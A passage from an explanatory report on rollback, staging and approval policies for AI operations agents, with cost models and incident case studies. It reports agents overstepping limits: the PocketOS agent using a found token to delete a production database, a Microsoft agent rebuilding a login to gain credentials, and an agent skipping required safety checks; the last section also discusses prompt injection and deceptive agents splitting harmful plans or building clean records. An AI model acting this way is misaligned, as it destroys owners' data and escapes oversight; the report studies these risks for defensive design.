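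Weaker kinds of recovery are often still possible. One is compensation, in which a second action offsets the first. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces this idea to the "saga" pattern of 1987, which splits a long database job into short steps and pairs each with a step that offsets it. Four classes cover most cases in operations work. The figures in the table are invented.

| Class | Example | Time to restore | Data lost | Last successful test |
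|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact undo | An agent edits a timeout in a versioned file, and nobody has edited the file since | 1 minute | None | Yesterday |
| Compensation by a second action | An agent rents ten extra servers, then cancels them | 15 minutes | None, but an hour's rent is gone | Last month |
| Restoration from a copy with some loss | An agent deletes a database table, and staff load last night's backup | 3 hours | Up to 24 hours of entries | 40 days ago |
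| No recovery | An agent emails a customer list to a stranger | Never | Nothing is missing, but the list is no longer secret | No test possible |

The class covers only what the team can restore. If a change causes a ten-minute outage, reversing the change exactly does not undo the outage.

Data loss also depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake. Railway, which hosts applications and databases, lets customers schedule daily backups, which it keeps for 6 days, and weekly backups, which it keeps for 27 days, according to Railway's *Backups*. A customer who uses both and notices a deletion at once loses at most about a day of data. If a change corrupts records for ten days before the customer notices, every daily copy contains the damage, and the newest clean copy may be 17 days old.

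### Snapshots, delayed deletion and cautious migrations

The simplest method is to take a snapshot before acting. Before the action runs, software outside the agent copies whatever the action will change, confirms that the copy is complete, and stores it where the agent's credentials cannot delete it. If the copy fails, the software should treat the action as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi's scheme requires. A snapshot of a settings file takes almost no time or storage, but a snapshot of a large database can be slow and expensive.

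With delayed deletion (also called soft deletion), a delete command only marks the data and hides it from users. A separate job erases the data after a waiting period, and until then anyone with the right permission can restore it by removing the mark. Since data loss was the most common harm in Wang and colleagues' incidents from ordinary use, this method probably reduces harm more for its cost than any other. The waiting period has to be longer than people take to notice a mistaken deletion. A 48-hour period that begins on Friday evening ends on Sunday evening, before most staff are back. Companies also need a way to erase data permanently, for example to meet privacy law, but an agent rarely needs the credential for it.

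Database migrations can keep the old form of the data until the new one has been shown to work. Suppose a team wants to split a "name" column into first and last names. It adds the two new columns, makes the program write both forms, copies the existing names across and compares the results. It then switches the program to read the new columns, and after some weeks it deletes the old one. Until then, the team can go back by switching the reads. The program must keep writing the old column after the switch, or going back would lose every name entered since. Before deleting the old column, the team also has to check that nothing still reads it, as something did in Google's payments outage of 2022.

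### From an operator's undo to an agent's

Restoring an old copy of a whole system normally throws away everything users did after the copy was made. Brown and Patterson (*Undo for Operators*, 2003) built an email server that avoids this in three steps, which they call rewind, repair and replay. A program in front of the server logs each user request as an intention, such as "delete this message". After a mistake, the operator rewinds all storage to an earlier time, repairs the fault, such as a badly configured spam filter, and replays the logged requests on the repaired server.

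Brown and Patterson tested this with half an hour of simulated peak traffic from 10,000 users. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mostly because of a workaround that let operators reverse the rewind. The storage device's own restore function took 8 seconds, but operators could not reverse it. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the requests had originally arrived, so half an hour of traffic took about 23 minutes. Logging added roughly half a second to the median session in which a user read mail, and a 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of logs. The experiment did not test whether operators with an undo button make better repairs or just take more risks.

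GoEx is a system that runs actions generated by a language model and is designed to let users undo them. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can judge a result more easily than a proposed command, so the model should act first and a person should then keep or undo the result. GoEx offers two kinds of undo. In "reversal", the model writes a second command to cancel the first, and GoEx tries the pair in an isolated container. In "versioning", GoEx holds a database transaction open until the user accepts it, or tracks files with the version-control program Git.

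Versioning guarantees that changes can be undone within the database or folder it covers, but it can make other users wait. Reversal avoids the wait but doesn't guarantee the undo, partly because the model writes both the undo command and its test. For calls to outside services, Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be "wrong at most once" before GoEx records that an undo failed. Even one failure is unacceptable if the call deletes a production database. Patil and colleagues describe a design but report no experiments on how often the model's undo commands work.

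Experiments came with STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs cloud systems and reverses any repair that makes matters worse. In the design that Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe, one agent at a time may change the system. It records the current state, runs at most 20 commands, and then measures severity:

*severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines*

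If a repair attempt ends with higher severity than it started with, or the system has crashed, STRATUS's undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest. For example, moving work off a machine might raise severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and STRATUS would keep that repair. If a bad software image raised severity from 15 to 30, STRATUS would return the system to its earlier state, with severity at 15. Severity after each attempt, including any undo, therefore never exceeds its starting value, provided that every undo is exact and nobody else changes the system in the meantime. To make every undo exact, STRATUS refuses commands that can't be undone and moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them.

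Chen and colleagues tested it on 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo after a failed repair, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retrying helped little unless the agent could first undo its failed attempt. The test had only 13 problems, but the gap is large. STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems on a second benchmark, but that result is less convincing because in eight problems it took advantage of artificial faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected programs.

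The severity formula also leaves out lost data. If nobody has queried a deleted table yet, its loss sets off no alert, and deleting a table that was causing errors could lower the score. STRATUS relies on its ban on irreversible commands to prevent data loss, and its developers acknowledge that the ban may miss some such commands.

Later systems check whether an action can be undone before it runs, or delay its effects. *POLAR* (2026) looks for a sequence of undo commands before a tool runs and, as Waghmare and Sufi describe it, rejects calls that score too low on reversibility. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's local changes in a separate copy and its outgoing messages in an outbox until the whole task passes a check. In 45 risky workflows, stand-ins for existing defenses stopped 14 violations before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon typically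 rolled back local changes in about 4 milliseconds, but it cannot roll back a message that has left the outbox.

Few agents in use seem to have anything similar. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability it found. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that evidence for practices such as agent rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. Real recoveries can also fail because of their scale or because the copies can't be accessed, and small test systems reveal little about either problem.

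### Atlassian, April 2022

Atlassian, which makes workplace software such as Jira, wanted to delete an outdated app from some customers' sites. According to Atlassian (2022), the team that requested the deletion supplied the IDs of whole sites instead of the app's IDs, and the deletion tool accepted either kind without a warning. Colleagues had reviewed which tool the script called and how, but they had not checked the IDs. Testing could not reveal the error because those IDs did not exist in the test environment. A first live run on 30 sites also went well because its list of IDs dated from before the mix-up.

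Atlassian's script could either mark data for deletion or delete it permanently. Somebody ran it in the permanent mode, according to a company statement in TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022). It deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes on 5 April. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard procedure. The first sign of trouble was a customer's support request, eight minutes after the script started.

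Atlassian had 30 days of backups and regularly tested them. It could restore a single site, but it had no procedure for restoring hundreds. Each database held many customers' data, so rolling one back would have erased the newer work of customers whose sites were intact. Engineers had to extract each deleted site's data separately. Their first method gave every site new ID numbers, took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch, and would have taken three weeks in all. A second method kept the old numbers, which cut the work to just over 30 steps and 12 hours. Engineers used it to restore 771 of the 883 sites between 14 and 17 April. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

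The script had also deleted customers' contact details, and the support form rejected anyone without a valid site address. Atlassian therefore had trouble reaching the people whose sites it was restoring.

Atlassian reports that each customer ultimately lost no more than five minutes of work, although 57 customers first received older copies and needed further repairs. The company met its one-hour target for data loss but missed its target for recovery time. The table above lists time and data loss separately because a record that said only "backups tested" would not have shown this difference. The test also has to match the size of the action.

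Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. It also promised to use delayed deletion everywhere, carry out these deletions in stages, and test restoration before each one. In a follow-up that November, Atlassian (2022) reported that fewer services could delete data, but that delayed deletion of whole sites was still to come.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups with a single request to its hosting provider, Railway.

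*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, confirms the deletion request. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used an older programming interface that carried them out immediately. The same request deleted the entries for the backups, so the backups appeared to be gone too.

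PocketOS got its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway's first replies suggested neither the database nor the backups were recoverable, but later described the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another location, but Abdelwahab does not say whether the restored data came from them. Jarmak cites a nine-second deletion with unrecoverable backups, which is probably this incident. If so, the detail about the backups is out of date.

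Although PocketOS got its data back, the deletion was not reversible in the sense that matters for granting an agent autonomy, because the company could not restore the database on its own and had to wait for its host to find a copy. By Waghmare and Sufi's second condition, this was not an exact undo even if every record came back. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and to the deletion of backups.

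### Where undo stops working

Restoring a backup can't recall information that has left the system. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undoing an action, whereas Waghmare and Sufi class anything deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it. The stricter view is safer for operations, because someone may read or copy a message before it is deleted. Payments can usually be compensated for with a refund, which returns the money but not the fees or the time.

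Delay helps here too. When Brown and Patterson's server could not deliver a message, it notified the sender that it would keep trying and held back the final rejection for about four hours. That gave the operator time to fix a faulty setting before anyone acted on the rejection. An agent's non-urgent outgoing messages could be held back similarly.

Other people's later work is a more common obstacle. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a text file, a colleague then edited another paragraph, and the researchers tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved file erased the colleague's paragraph in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes removed only the agent's edit, but when both had edited the same line, a person had to decide what to keep. In a database test, dropping a table that the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state but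 also destroyed a row that somebody had since added. A check that compares the restored state with the snapshot would pass both harmful rollbacks.

An undo command can also reverse the wrong change. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent save a change in Git, and a contributor then saved another. The standard command for undoing the latest change removed the contributor's change from the history and kept the agent's. Sometimes the copy used for the rollback is faulty, as in Azure's outage of 29 October 2025.

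Agents may not know whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault in which the service carried out the request but its confirmation got lost. Agents completed 83.5% of tasks in the normal runs. They recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the tasks they could do. Agents that simply retried caused a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of runs.

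Giving a repeated request the same identifier as the original lowered the duplicate rate only to 45.4%, because just three of the twelve services tested supported identifiers. Those three produced no duplicates. The main test used two small models (3 and 8 billion parameters), but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between performing actions and recovering from failures in newer commercial models. An agent that doesn't receive a confirmation should check what happened before it retries or undoes anything.

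Labels on tools don't reliably show whether an action can be undone either. Many tools carry hints from their makers about whether they are destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes, the results differed from their registry for 118 of 481 tools. The registry is also unreliable. In an AI-assisted review, Sufi agreed with it on only 75 of 148 tools and rated 67 of the others as harder to undo. If a developer of the scheme disagrees with about half the labels reviewed, an agent's own opinion that an action is reversible should carry little weight.

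### A requirement that someone can test

A company can replace such opinions with a rule: an agent needs a person's approval for any action unless a rehearsal within the past 30 days restored the system after the same kind of action. The rehearsal should count only if it meets these conditions:

- It covered at least as many items as the agent may change.
- The company's own staff or software carried it out, using copies that the agent's credentials cannot reach.
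- Time and data loss stayed within limits that the system's owner had set.
- Work that other people did after the action survived.

Actions that send something outside the company qualify as reversible only if the software holds them long enough for someone to cancel. The software that executes an action must check when its rollback was last rehearsed and block the action if that was too long ago. At PocketOS, a rule inside the agent's own tools would have failed, because the agent bypassed those tools with a token it had found.

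Atlassian's deletion would have failed the condition on size, since the company had rehearsed restoring only single sites and the script deleted 883. Reviewers had approved the script, so approval alone did not protect those sites. If the request had included the line "no tested restore for more than one site", the reviewers would have had a reason to ask for a smaller batch or the recoverable mode.

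Rehearsals reduce the need for approval only to the extent that the restore is dependable. In the earlier example of mistaken database deletions, each review avoided $2,500 of harm on average. Suppose a working restore cuts the cost of a mistake from $1 million to $5,000. Each review then avoids only about $37 of harm if the restore works 99% of the time, but about $510 if it works 80% of the time.

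A single rehearsal isn't enough to tell those two rates apart. Even 30 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, and it takes about 300 to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. Automatic nightly restores would reach 300 in ten months. A monthly rehearsal mainly catches restores that don't work at all or that take two weeks.

The rule may not reduce approval requests much at first. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs under a policy that required approval unless an action had no effect or could be undone exactly. That policy produced 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under a cruder policy based on whether a tool reads or writes. Saving a copy beforehand removed only one request, because only one action was a file edit that qualified. A company would avoid more requests by finding out which changes its agents make most often and building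 a tested way to reverse them.

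## Combining the controls in an approval policy for an operations agent

Staged rollouts, limits and tested restores all reduce the harm that a reviewer might otherwise prevent. The value of a person's approval therefore depends on which other controls are already in place, and a worked example shows how much.

### What review adds to staging

Suppose an operations agent makes 10,000 changes a month. All the inputs below are assumptions, though two of them are close to published figures.

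| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that are harmful | 2%, or 200 a month | Close to ING's 2.4% |
| Harm if a harmful change takes full effect | 100 units | Invented |
| Share of harmful changes a reviewer catches | 20% | Invented |
| Share of harmful changes staging catches | 80% | Below the roughly 95% that Gandalf caught at Azure |
| Harm done before staging stops a change | 1% of the full harm | A first slice of 1% of users |

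The ING figure, from Kapel and colleagues, covers only severe incidents at a bank where people approve every change, so an agent's rate could be quite different.

With no controls, the 200 harmful changes cause 20,000 units of harm a month. Reviewing every change catches 40 of them and leaves 16,000 units. Staging stops 160 changes after each has done one unit of harm and misses the other 40, which do their full harm, leaving 4,160 units. If people also review every change before it enters the pipeline, the harm falls by a fifth, to 3,328 units.

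The 10,000 reviews therefore save 832 units, or 0.083 units each. If a unit is worth $10, a review is worth 83 cents, which pays for about 50 seconds of an engineer's time at $60 an hour.

Suppose the agent also makes 50 irreversible requests a month, such as permanent deletions, and one of them is a mistake that would cause 20,000 units of harm. Staging can't help with these. A reviewer who sees only these 50 requests and catches half of the mistakes prevents 10,000 units of harm a month on average, or 200 units per review. That is about 2,400 times as much as a review of an ordinary change prevents.

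### When reviewing everything is worth it

The gain from reviewing one ordinary change is the gate's benefit without staging, multiplied by the share of harm that staging leaves:

*gain per review = p × s × D × (1 − d + d × e)*

Here *p* is the share of changes that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful changes that the reviewer catches, *D* is the full harm from each one, *d* is the share that staging catches, and *e* is the fraction of *D* done before staging stops a change. The table changes one input at a time.

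| Input changed | Units saved by 10,000 reviews | Value of one review at $10 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 832 | $0.83 |
| Staging catches 95% | 238 | $0.24 |
| Reviewer catches 50% | 2,080 | $2.08 |
| Staging catches only 20% | 3,208 | $3.21 |
| Staging is impossible | 4,000 | $4.00 |
| 10% of changes are harmful | 4,160 | $4.16 |
| Each harmful change costs 5,000 units | 41,600 | $41.60 |

If a review takes three minutes and costs $3, reviewing every change saves more than it costs in the last four rows. Universal review makes sense for an unreliable agent, for a system where ordinary mistakes cause very large losses, and for changes that a pipeline can't test. But where staging catches only 20%, raising that to 80% would save 11,880 units, compared with 3,208 from review. If reviewers wrongly stop 1% of the harmless changes and each delay costs 5 units, the delays cancel out 490 of the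 832 units saved by review.

The calculation assumes that reviewers and staging miss faults independently of each other. Review saves only 40 units if the 40 harmful changes that reviewers catch are all ones that staging would have stopped anyway, but 4,000 if they are the 40 that staging misses. Reviewers should therefore look for what a canary can't show, such as a wrong recipient or a deletion that starts after the test period.

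Universal review can also weaken the review of irreversible requests, which matters most. If the same people review everything, and the extra 10,000 requests lower their catch rate on irreversible requests from 50% to 45%, the company loses 1,000 units and gains 832. If the rate falls to 20%, it loses 6,000 units for the same gain. Salomon and colleagues warn that poorly placed approvals turn into "click-through theater".

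Even the selective policy leaves an average loss of 14,160 units, and 10,000 of those come from the irreversible requests. Suppose delayed deletion works 99% of the time and, when it works, cuts the loss from that monthly mistake to 100 units. The expected loss from the mistake would then be about 300 units, even without review. A company should therefore try to make an action reversible before it assigns someone to approve it.

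### A decision table

An action's exposure, reversibility and novelty can determine how much freedom the agent gets. Exposure is the most the action can affect under limits that the agent can't change. Reversibility depends on whether the company has recently rehearsed a restore of the same size, and whether the restore time and data loss stayed within the owner's limits. Novelty depends on the agent's record with this kind of action on this kind of system.

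| Exposure | Reversibility | Familiar action | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replaceable item, such as one of 20 copies of a service | Tested restore | Act freely | Act in stages, starting in a test environment |
| Many items that can change separately | Tested restore | Act in stages | Ask first, then act in stages |
| A whole service at once | Tested restore | Ask first | Ask first |
| Anything less than the last row | Restore untested, outside its limits or impossible | Ask first | Ask first |
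| A whole production system with no tested restore, its backups, or the agent's own permissions, limits and logs | Any | Never | Never |

Even under "act freely", the agent stays within its caps and software outside it records every action. "Never" means that a person must do the work with their own credentials. AWS already has such a tier. According to the guide that Takayama quotes, its agent refuses, even with approval, to perform deletions, change the boundaries on its own permissions, or hand a role to another service. Handing over a role could indirectly extend the agent's reach.

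An agent can skip safety checks because a situation looks familiar. Microsoft's engineers told their agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to its memory of an earlier safe shutdown and went ahead. A safer rule would move an action to "ask first" whenever a required check is missing or out of date, no matter how often the agent has done it before.

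The loan service example shows a weakness in the table's "ask first" rule. The new retention setting permanently deletes documents, so the agent would have to ask, and the reviewer would probably approve the change without noticing the wrong unit. If the service kept deleted documents for 30 days and the company had tested restoring them, the change could go out in stages, and staff could restore the missing documents after applicants complained.

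Dayos, a company that sells AI automation, already uses a similar scheme, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's digital and media regulator. Dayos scored each type of internal IT ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether human oversight was realistic. Its agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval to act on 30%, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

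Dayos puts access requests in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. But revoking access doesn't undo what someone has already read, so access to sensitive data would fall under "ask first" in the table above. Dayos audits a sample of these tickets every two weeks, so a mistaken grant could stay in place for that long. The case study reports $121,000 a year in saved license costs but no error rate, so it doesn't show how well the tiers work.

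### How an agent earns or loses freedom

An action moves from "new" to "familiar" when the agent has made enough similar changes without harm. How many is enough depends on the failure rate the company will accept. Suppose a review costs $3, the reviewer catches 20% of harmful changes, and each harmful change costs $1,000. Without staging, review costs more than it saves once the failure rate falls below 1.5%.

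The table shows how many changes the agent needs for 95% confidence that its failure rate is below a chosen level.

| Failure rate to rule out | Changes needed with no failures | Changes needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

For the 1.5% in the example, the agent must complete 199 changes without a failure. Good agents will often need longer trials because even an agent that fails only 0.5% of the time has just a 22% chance of completing 299 changes without a failure.

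The two to four weeks of observation that Microsoft suggests may be too short for an uncommon action. An action that occurs five times a week provides only 20 examples in four weeks. Twenty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%, and reaching 299 successes would take more than a year. For common actions, two weeks may be plenty. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency, advises increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. Requiring a set number of changes before each increase would give a company a way to check that it is following this advice.

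A change should count as successful only after any damage has had time to appear. In the loan service, that takes more than 30 hours. If a reviewer corrects a harmful proposal before approving it, the proposal should count as a failure, because nobody will correct the agent once it acts alone.

An agent's success with restarts is weak evidence that it can handle database migrations. Under the scheme in Jarmak's book, an agent gains authority one step at a time within one class of action, evidence doesn't carry over to other classes, and some actions always need approval. The worked example supports a permanent approval requirement for irreversible requests. At 50 such requests a month, an agent would need five years without a mistake to show a failure rate below 0.1%. At a 0.1% failure rate, losses from these requests would still average 1,000 units a month.

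One reasonable rule is to demote an agent after four failures in its last 300 changes of the same kind, since withdrawing autonomy after a single failure would keep demoting good agents. Over 300 changes, an agent that fails 0.2% of the time has about a 0.3% chance of reaching four failures, while one that fails 2% of the time has about an 85% chance. Some events should end autonomy immediately, such as an attempt to get around a limit, a false report of what the agent did, or a restore that doesn't work.

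The agent's record should also expire when the agent changes. A new model or tool is a reason to start again. AWS advertises that its agent also learns from past investigations, so its behavior can change between releases too. Counting only recent changes in the record helps, and a company should repeat part of the trial after a major update to the agent's memory.

### Products, official guidance and law

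Amazon's main operations agent comes closer to universal review than the decision table does. AWS says each approval request shows the exact operation, the target and the rollback steps. A reviewer can spot a wrong target, but the rollback steps may never have been tested. AWS also restricts the agent to a list of supported operations. In Takayama's test, the agent could not restore a deleted firewall rule because that operation wasn't on the list, even though its own repair plan included restoring the rule.

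Amazon gives its cost-management agent more freedom. When customers set up an automation, they can authorize the agent to create tickets without asking, according to AWS's *Agent guardrail control*. The agent never needs approval to post to the workplace chat service Slack. That is reasonable for routine messages inside a company, but a channel shared with the company's own customers would need "ask first".

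Microsoft's engineers write that in production every change needs human approval and deletions are blocked, but the company's documentation lists Autonomous as the default for new incident response plans and scheduled tasks. The engineers may be describing Microsoft's own use of the agent. They consider approval of every change safe but crude, because a person still has to operate the system click by click. They are building a separate guard that would score each action by the operation, the target and the evidence behind it, and send only the risky ones to a person. They call this the least settled part of their design.

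IMDA's guidance comes closest to the policy proposed here. IMDA considers continuous oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and recommends requiring approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also advises companies to monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Approving a long command within two seconds, for example, is a clear warning sign.

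Security agencies are more cautious. In May 2026, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In a passage quoted by TinyFish, it tells organizations to expect unexpected behavior and to prioritize "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The accompanying notice (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends limiting agents to low-risk tasks. An organization that followed this strictly would move many of the table's "ask first" actions to "never". That may be sensible for a power company but costly for a business whose agent could do no worse than slow down its website.

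For government agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* lists kill switches, rollback and a return to the last known safe state. Someone needs to test that state, because in Azure's outage of 29 October 2025 the copy saved for rollback was faulty.

Banks in the EU must also meet the approval duty in the Digital Operational Resilience Act. As Kapel and colleagues summarize it, Article 9 calls for risk-based procedures, but they mention no duty for a person to approve each change. ING does require a person to approve each change, but that rule appears to be the bank's own. A standing rule might therefore satisfy the duty for low-risk actions, although a bank should check with its regulator before relying on one. The bank would still have to record and verify every restart the agent performed without asking. AWS's logs could help with the "ask first" actions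 because they link each approval and action to the person who approved it.

### If the agent is manipulated or pursues the wrong goal

The most serious objection to this policy is that most of the data behind it describe well-meaning people and conventional automation. An AI agent may follow an attacker's instructions, pursue the wrong goal or repeat one mistake thousands of times. Unauthorized actions could then cause so much more harm that the share of harm caused by authorized changes is no longer a useful guide.

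Operations agents are especially open to manipulation because they read logs, tickets and labels that outsiders may be able to write to. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, an attack called prompt injection. AWS's security documentation lists its agent's inability to change resources as one safeguard against this. The write actions that AWS added in August 2026 weaken that safeguard for customers who turn them on.

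An agent can also exceed its authority when no attacker is involved. In an early test at Microsoft, an agent's access token expired while it was preparing a code change. The agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens. The researcher's help did not make this an approved way to obtain credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns of agents that technically achieve an objective through a loophole their user never intended. It advises individuals to have a person review and approve agents' actions.

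The worked example understates these dangers. If one misunderstanding causes all 200 harmful changes, staging tends to catch all of them or none. The average loss is still 4,160 units a month, but the loss is 200 units in four months out of five and 20,000 in the other. Deliberate concealment raises the average. If a tenth of the harmful changes are built to pass every health check, the loss with staging rises to 5,744 units, and if all of them are, staging does not reduce the loss.

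This objection is a good reason not to apply the 80% to 99% approval range to agents, and it makes limits outside the agent's control more important. It does not justify sending every change to a person, because a deceptive agent can write a convincing request and a tired reviewer will approve it.

Approval works best against manipulation when the software that enforces the gate, rather than the agent, displays the command and target. A reviewer can then notice that an agent repairing a web server has requested to export the customer database. But an agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each look ordinary. Staging catches a manipulated change only if the damage shows up in the measurements, and copying data to an outsider may not affect those measurements.

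Limits work regardless of the agent's intentions, provided the agent can't get around them. After the token incident and others, Microsoft moved the agent's code into an isolated virtual machine that can reach only approved destinations. The agent no longer holds real credentials. It gets a placeholder that works for one call, one destination and one operation, and software outside the machine exchanges the placeholder for the real credential. This setup would have stopped the agent from collecting tokens, but the engineers still found gaps. The agent could reach a blocked action through another tool in one case, and in another, an outside tool could start doing more after Microsoft had approved it.

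Caps and partitions also limit the damage from a repeated mistake, if they apply to all agents together. Tested restores can repair deletions, even malicious ones, as long as the agent can't reach the backups, but they can't undo a leak. One of Microsoft's agents found a customer's password in a code repository and repeated it in its report. It also stored the password in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it. Changing the password would make any stolen copy useless, but wouldn't undo what an attacker had already done with it.

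For this case, the policy also needs a rule that an agent loses "act freely" for the rest of a task once it reads text that an outsider could have written. Most incident work involves logs, which often contain such text, so the drawback is that many restarts would have to go through the pipeline, though they would not need a person's approval.

A good record is weak protection against a manipulated or deceptive agent. Three hundred successful restarts show how the agent behaves under ordinary conditions, but an agent waiting for more authority could produce the same record. The "never" row should therefore stay closed to every agent, no matter how many successful changes it has made.
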